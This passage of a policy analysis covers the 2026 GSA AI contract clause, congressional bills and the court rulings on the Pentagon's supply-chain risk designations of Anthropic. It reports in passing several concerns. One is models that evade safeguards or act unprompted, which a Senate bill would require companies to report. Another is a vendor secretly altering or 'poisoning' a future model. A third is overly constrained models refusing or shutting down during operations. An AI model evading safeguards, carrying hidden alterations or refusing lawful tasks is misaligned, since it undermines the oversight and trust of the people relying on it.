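GSA, a civilian agency, made the most ambitious public attempt to write "any lawful use" into standard terms. On 6 March, two days after Anthropic received its designation letter, GSA proposed a clause for AI sold through its government-wide contracts. According to LexBlog, the clause would have overridden every other contract term about AI, including a vendor's commercial license.

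The March draft gave the government a license to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It barred the contractor's content moderation and guardrails from blocking lawful government tasks, but did not require the contractor to retrain the model. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* called this provision a clear response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

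GSA's draft went further in one respect than Hegseth's order, which concerned only what a contract permits. The draft would have let an official require the vendor to turn off a filter that blocked a lawful request. But the vendor would not have had to retrain the model, so any refusals it had learned in training would have remained.

GSA's March draft also allowed the government to test a vendor's AI system for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time, without disclosing its methods, and to suspend or end the contract if the vendor failed to meet the Unbiased AI Principles. Keeping the methods secret makes the tests harder to cheat, but it leaves a vendor that loses a contract with little chance to dispute the result. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) also noted a rule that contractors could use only AI developed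 and produced in the United States.

The lawful-use wording alarmed civil liberties advocates. According to Ho (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation told GSA that "lawful" was a low bar and gave examples such as psychological profiles of benefits applicants and loyalty screening of government employees.

GSA dropped the license for any lawful purpose from its second draft, published in June. Crowell & Moring welcomed other concessions, including written notice and a chance to fix problems before GSA could end a contract for cause.

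### What industry objected to

The June draft drew more than 75 comments. Some companies complained mainly that GSA had made the wrong people responsible. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir thought it irrational to hold a platform provider accountable for models it does not control. Palantir argued that GSA had no authority to issue the rule and wanted it withdrawn altogether.

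Nvidia raised the opposite concern, that a company publishing an open model may never deal with the government or see its data, and so could not meet the clause's requirements. Contractors would then have to avoid such models. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," Nvidia wrote.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement raised a related problem with the requirement for unbiased AI, arguing that contractors who merely operate a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The objection is sound, because a reseller can pass on a developer's documents and edit a system prompt but cannot correct a slant that comes from training data it has never seen. Tenaglia's guidance handles this better because it bases what a vendor must disclose on what the vendor is likely to know.

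### The final GSA clause

GSA released its final text at the end of September as a class deviation. It took effect on 19 October, the day before Tenaglia signed his memo. Contracting officers could use it immediately and could add it to existing contracts. A formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, was still to come.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
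| Lawful use | License for "any lawful Government purpose"; guardrails may not block lawful tasks | License dropped | No such license reported |
| Ideological bias | Vendor must meet the Unbiased AI Principles | Ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually |
| Suspending a model | Allowed if the vendor fails to meet the principles | Allowed until the vendor fixes performance problems | Allowed at any time |
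| Vendor's share of the cost of removing a model | No cap reported | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The GSA policy no longer bans building ideological judgments into a model. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritizes accuracy and objectivity. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. This wording closely follows the truth-seeking principle in Trump's order, but little of the order's neutrality principle remains.

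GSA kept the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". It can therefore test a model's output as well as the vendor's claims about it, but it has not published a passing score or a definition of ideological content.

A contractor must also tell the government within seven days about any major change that increases bias, makes answers less truthful or reduces "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". GSA thus treats weaker guardrails as a risk buyers should know about, whereas the Pentagon had wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI's models.

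The clause still overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This matters less than it would have in March, when the clause included a license for any lawful purpose. That license would have conflicted with, for example, a vendor's ban on psychological profiles of benefits applicants. Without the license, such a ban presumably survives. Wiley Rein also says the clause does not apply when a contractor uses an LLM only in its internal systems.

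Many critics were relieved. "Hallelujah," Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told Will (2026) in *'Hallelujah'*. She said the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", although GSA could not avoid Trump's order entirely. Contractors must still give the government documents and test methods related to the Unbiased AI Principles on request.

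Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported tests for bias but worried about "unsolicited ideological content" because people disagree about what is ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the factual-answer requirement to pressure a vendor, but with less room for "political weaponization" than before. Their concern is reasonable because GSA can suspend a model at any time, and a vendor that depends on government sales might change its product to avoid suspension.

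### Bills in Congress

On 4 March, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act. According to his office's *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon's Misguided AI Posture* (2026), it would stop the Pentagon from retaliating against developers that put safeguards on high-risk technology. The amendment would have protected companies from blacklisting without requiring the Pentagon to buy from them. It failed in committee, Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reported.

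By early October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, had proposed a bill covering companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, with some further conditions. The bill does not address what the military may do with their models. The companies would have to report who can access their model weights, any known sabotage, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights and seven days to report a serious flaw, and would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate, as Vincent reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). This would give the Pentagon more information than a model card does, particularly about the "imperfect alignment" that Hegseth was willing to risk.

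The most important proposals are in the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12. According to MeriTalk, the bill would create a program to track AI failures and vulnerabilities across the department, and a framework for authorizing and deploying new models faster. The framework would write Hegseth's emphasis on speed into law, though the tracking program might slow some deployments by exposing problems.

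The Senate Armed Services Committee focused more on weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traced most of the committee's text to a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The committee would write into law the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" that now exists only in Directive 3000.09. To meet it, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. AI could never decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

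The text includes substantial parts of a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) described his aim as keeping human authority over lethal force.

"Any lawful use" contracts would remain legal, but this would change what they permit. If "lawful" means lawful at the time of use, such a contract becomes stricter when Congress tightens the law. The same statute would apply to Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT, whatever each company had negotiated. The Pentagon could no longer loosen the rule by revising its own directive. Congress rather than a company would set the limits, which is close to what Amodei's critics wanted.

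However, the limits would be looser than Anthropic's. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also gave the job of checking such systems to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. If Congress accepted both the rule and the cut, the office would have to test more weapons with much less money.

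The Arms Control Association found the text less specific than rival Democratic bills about protecting Americans from domestic surveillance. An Army command that bought location data on 2 million phones might therefore face few new legal obstacles.

In *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, Cooper and Burke (2026) noted that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but they could cite only the committee's version from the Senate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), described the House and Senate as already working to reconcile their texts. The bill was still pending on 3 December, when The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering adding stricter controls on AI chip exports to it.

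## The court rulings and the replacement of Claude

While Congress debated who should limit military AI, two federal courts ruled on Hegseth's actions against Claude's supplier, which had set its own limits on the model's use. Nobody in court disputed that the department could stop buying Claude. The courts disagreed about penalties against the supplier, such as keeping it out of other companies' defense work.

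### The freedom not to buy

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". When she blocked the government's measures in March, she specified that her order did not require the department to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. Hegseth could therefore have enforced the January standard by ending Anthropic's contract, and the company would have had little to sue over.

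That freedom has one limit. An agency can't drop a supplier simply for criticizing it, because the Supreme Court has given government contractors some First Amendment protection since 1996. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, the lawyer would not say yes or no. Lin wrote that earlier cases had already settled the question. An agency can much more easily defend dropping a supplier for refusing to accept a contract term. Neither court struck down any part of the January memo.

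### Two designations under two laws

On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) called the step unprecedented.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What Hegseth kept Claude out of | National security systems | The department's information systems, including contractors' work on them |
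| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March, for Anthropic | 8 April, for the department |
| Main ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the department (2–1) |

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" helps explain the opposite results. The 2010 law required the government to portray an American company as something like an enemy, while the 2018 law required it to show only a risk that somebody would sabotage or otherwise manipulate the product.

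Anthropic sued over both designations on 9 March. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The 2010 law has no such rule, so Anthropic contested that designation in the trial court in San Francisco, where the company is based. In the same suit, it challenged Trump's ban on federal use of its products and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it.

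Vincent reported that Michael accused Anthropic of shopping for a friendly court in California and called the Washington case more important. The accusation is weak, since companies commonly sue where they are based, but he was right about the Washington case. Either designation was enough to keep Claude out of classified systems, so Anthropic had to win both cases to restore its access.

### The California rulings

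On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. She suspended the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She wrote that punishing Anthropic for drawing public attention to the dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The government appealed a week later but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

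Lin issued her full decision on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

The government argued that the case involved a contract dispute, not speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had publicly explained its position on a matter of great public importance. She relied mainly on the officials' words as evidence of their motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation.

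The government's best argument was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, but officials had acted only after it refused the "any lawful use" clause. Lin replied that the department had accepted the same restrictions for two years while praising Claude and granting the company a top secret clearance. Nothing in the government's record mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers had covered the dispute. She accepted that the department might have "quietly made a deal" later, but thought this would only have confirmed that the earlier measures were a public punishment.

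Lin's reasoning is less convincing where she infers that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties even by accepting Hegseth's terms. She based this on government lawyers having written that the company might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. But officials might have distrusted Anthropic only because it refused the terms.

The breadth of the penalties is stronger evidence of retaliation, because a refusal to change one military contract doesn't explain it. Trump's ban covered agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth's order to contractors covered business that had nothing to do with the military. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to issue the order, yet he never withdrew it.

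### The changing account of the risk

Lin also found that the government had changed its explanation of the danger. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it could not access a model on the military's systems, he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, the government argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

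Michael also cited a leaked memo in which Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater". The article that revealed the memo was dated 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, so it could hardly have influenced his decision.

The lawsuit came closest to Hegseth's January standard on the remaining issue, which was trust. Government lawyers feared that Anthropic would "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", which resembles the ideological tuning Hegseth had banned. The fear has some basis, because a developer shapes a model's behavior in training, and a hidden change could be hard to find. But any developer could make such a change, and the department offered no evidence that its existing tests of each new Claude model would miss it. The department also did not claim that an audit of the Claude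 models already in use had found anything malicious.

Lin ruled that the 2010 law concerns covert acts, such as inserting malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps, including a reasoned consideration of milder measures and a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments in a reorganization, but nobody had changed the rules.

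She also held that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The Pentagon had labeled Hesai a "Chinese military company", and the appeals court found that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai first.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she cleared the agencies that had taken no part in the measures. Five other agencies, including NASA, had taken only interim steps. They won on one claim about their legal authority to cut ties with Anthropic but lost on free speech and due process.

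Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agreed with Lin that the words "national security" must not end judicial review, but argued that she had paid too little attention to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to replace the supplier, which Lin allowed, but it does not justify telling every military contractor to stop doing business with the company.

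### The Washington rulings

By contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the military obtains "vital AI technology" during a war. They also agreed to speed up the case.

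The two early rulings together left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. MeriTalk reported that defense contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the April order a "resounding victory for military readiness".

At the hearing on 19 May, the judges questioned both sides closely. Whitford (2026) reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach". In June the department gave Anthropic its answer to a request to reconsider the designation. Anthropic filed a second petition, presumably against that answer, and the court combined the two petitions.

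On 25 September the D.C. Circuit denied both petitions in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Henderson dissented. Katsas held that the department "had ample support" for concluding that further use of Claude in its systems posed a risk the 2018 law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He considered weighing the dangers of a new technology part of the defense secretary's job.

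The majority agreed with Hegseth that Anthropic's safety restrictions could compromise military operations. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

This fits poorly with the evidence in California that Anthropic could not shut down a copy of Claude on the military's systems. Katsas's worry makes more sense as a fear that a future Claude might refuse an order because of its training. But that fear applies at least as well to OpenAI, which had kept control of the filters around its models on classified networks.

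The best defense of the majority is that judges normally ask whether an agency's decision has reasonable support, not which supplier is safest, and they are especially reluctant to second-guess the military in wartime. Because the 2018 law refers to "any person," Katsas also did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile.

Henderson thought the law was narrower than that. According to a summary of her dissent in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), the law covers suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it, and Congress had hostile states in mind, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. The words "any person" count against her point about hostile states. Her argument from the verbs is stronger, since a published contract term is not normally called sabotage or manipulation.

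### Why both rulings can stand

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws differ and partly because they were reviewing different measures. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing Hegseth's decision to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain. Lin also had to judge Trump's ban and the order to contractors, which were harder to defend.

The courts also disagreed about the motive for the 3 March decisions. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority attributed the designation to the company's refusal to accept contract terms (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Both courts considered largely the same memo by Michael.

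They also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. The 2018 law normally gives a supplier notice and time to respond, but it lets the secretary act at once when national security is urgently at stake. The majority accepted that Hegseth could use this exception. Yet Trump and Hegseth had given the military up to six months to stop using Claude, and Michael was still trying to sign a contract with Anthropic on the day it received its designation letter. Five weeks before denying Anthropic the right to be heard, the same court had granted that right to Hesai, a Chinese company.

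Neither court has to follow the other. The California ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its private dealings with defense contractors, while the Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Full appeals courts rarely agree to do this, and usually only when a decision conflicts with earlier ones or raises a question of exceptional importance. Anthropic said its case met both tests. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported its argument that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also repeated its complaints about retaliation and the lack of notice. Law360's *Anthropic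 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's warning that the ruling exposed American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

No outside briefs on the petition itself are known. At the earlier stage, Anthropic drew unusually wide support from former service secretaries, 149 former judges, former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government. Such briefs don't decide cases, but these show that the objections came from well beyond the AI industry and from both political camps.

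Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The panel's makeup may also matter, since Trump appointed two of its three judges, Katsas and Rao, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted. But three cases are thin evidence, and the full court might hesitate to overrule the military on a security question. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and no news of a decision had appeared by early December.

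### Moving the military off Claude

The department replaced Anthropic's products without waiting for the courts. Its offices had until about 1 September to remove them. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Palantir's work, including the Maven platform, had moved months earlier. By early October the department had confirmed that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The process took about seven months from Trump's order, roughly a month longer than he had allowed.

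ChatGPT and Grok replaced Claude on Maven, and Michael said the change had "been great". He also said that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, it had been a mistake to depend on one model because the leading developer can change from month to month. That is a sound reason to have several suppliers, but it doesn't justify excluding Anthropic.

The department has not published what the move cost or how the new models compare with Claude on the same military tasks. Without that comparison, outsiders can't tell whether the military gained or lost capability. The speed of the move suggests that Claude was easier to replace than officials had feared in February, although a model can be in use long before its users learn where it fails.

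Contractors bore some of the cost. Trade associations told Lin that their members had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and faced having to rebuild products for the government. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defense agency.

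Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defense-related customers by 50% to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown during the spring. Lin gave this growth little weight because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then.

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's help. In April the company announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials, and according to news reports cited by Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying the model. Government lawyers gave Lin no evidence to explain why officials would want help from a company they considered an intolerable risk.

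In June Trump issued a milder remedy, a memo requiring vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, Constantin reported. A determined saboteur would ignore the rule, but it addresses the more ordinary danger that a supplier might change its product during a dispute. It also applies to every vendor, not just the one singled out by the designation.

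### What other suppliers can expect

The rulings still allow suppliers to ask for limits and the department to accept them, as it did with OpenAI. The danger to suppliers is that officials may later change their minds. Anthropic's signed contract, with its long-standing restrictions, did not protect the company once Hegseth wanted different terms.

A supplier is probably safest if it refuses before the military depends on its product. Katsas's holding concerned the risk from the "continued integration" of Claude into the department's systems, and it would be hard to find that risk in a model the department had never installed. Google, for example, withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in February and still signed a classified agreement in April. The advantage of refusing early gives cautious companies a reason to avoid defense work altogether, which would leave the department with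 fewer models to choose from.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, criticized the September ruling. It argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court had widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain of their position. The concern is reasonable, because all challenges under the 2018 law go to the D.C. Circuit. A future defense secretary could use that law against another supplier, and Lin's narrower reading of the 2010 law would not help that supplier.

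Contractors may also become more careful about publicizing disputes with the department, as Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested. In principle, the First Amendment still protects a supplier that criticizes the Pentagon. But a supplier that refuses a contract term and publicly explains why now has to persuade the D.C. Circuit that the department punished it for the explanation rather than for the refusal. Anthropic could not do that even with a memo that complained about its behavior "through the press", so a company with weaker evidence would have little reason to try.
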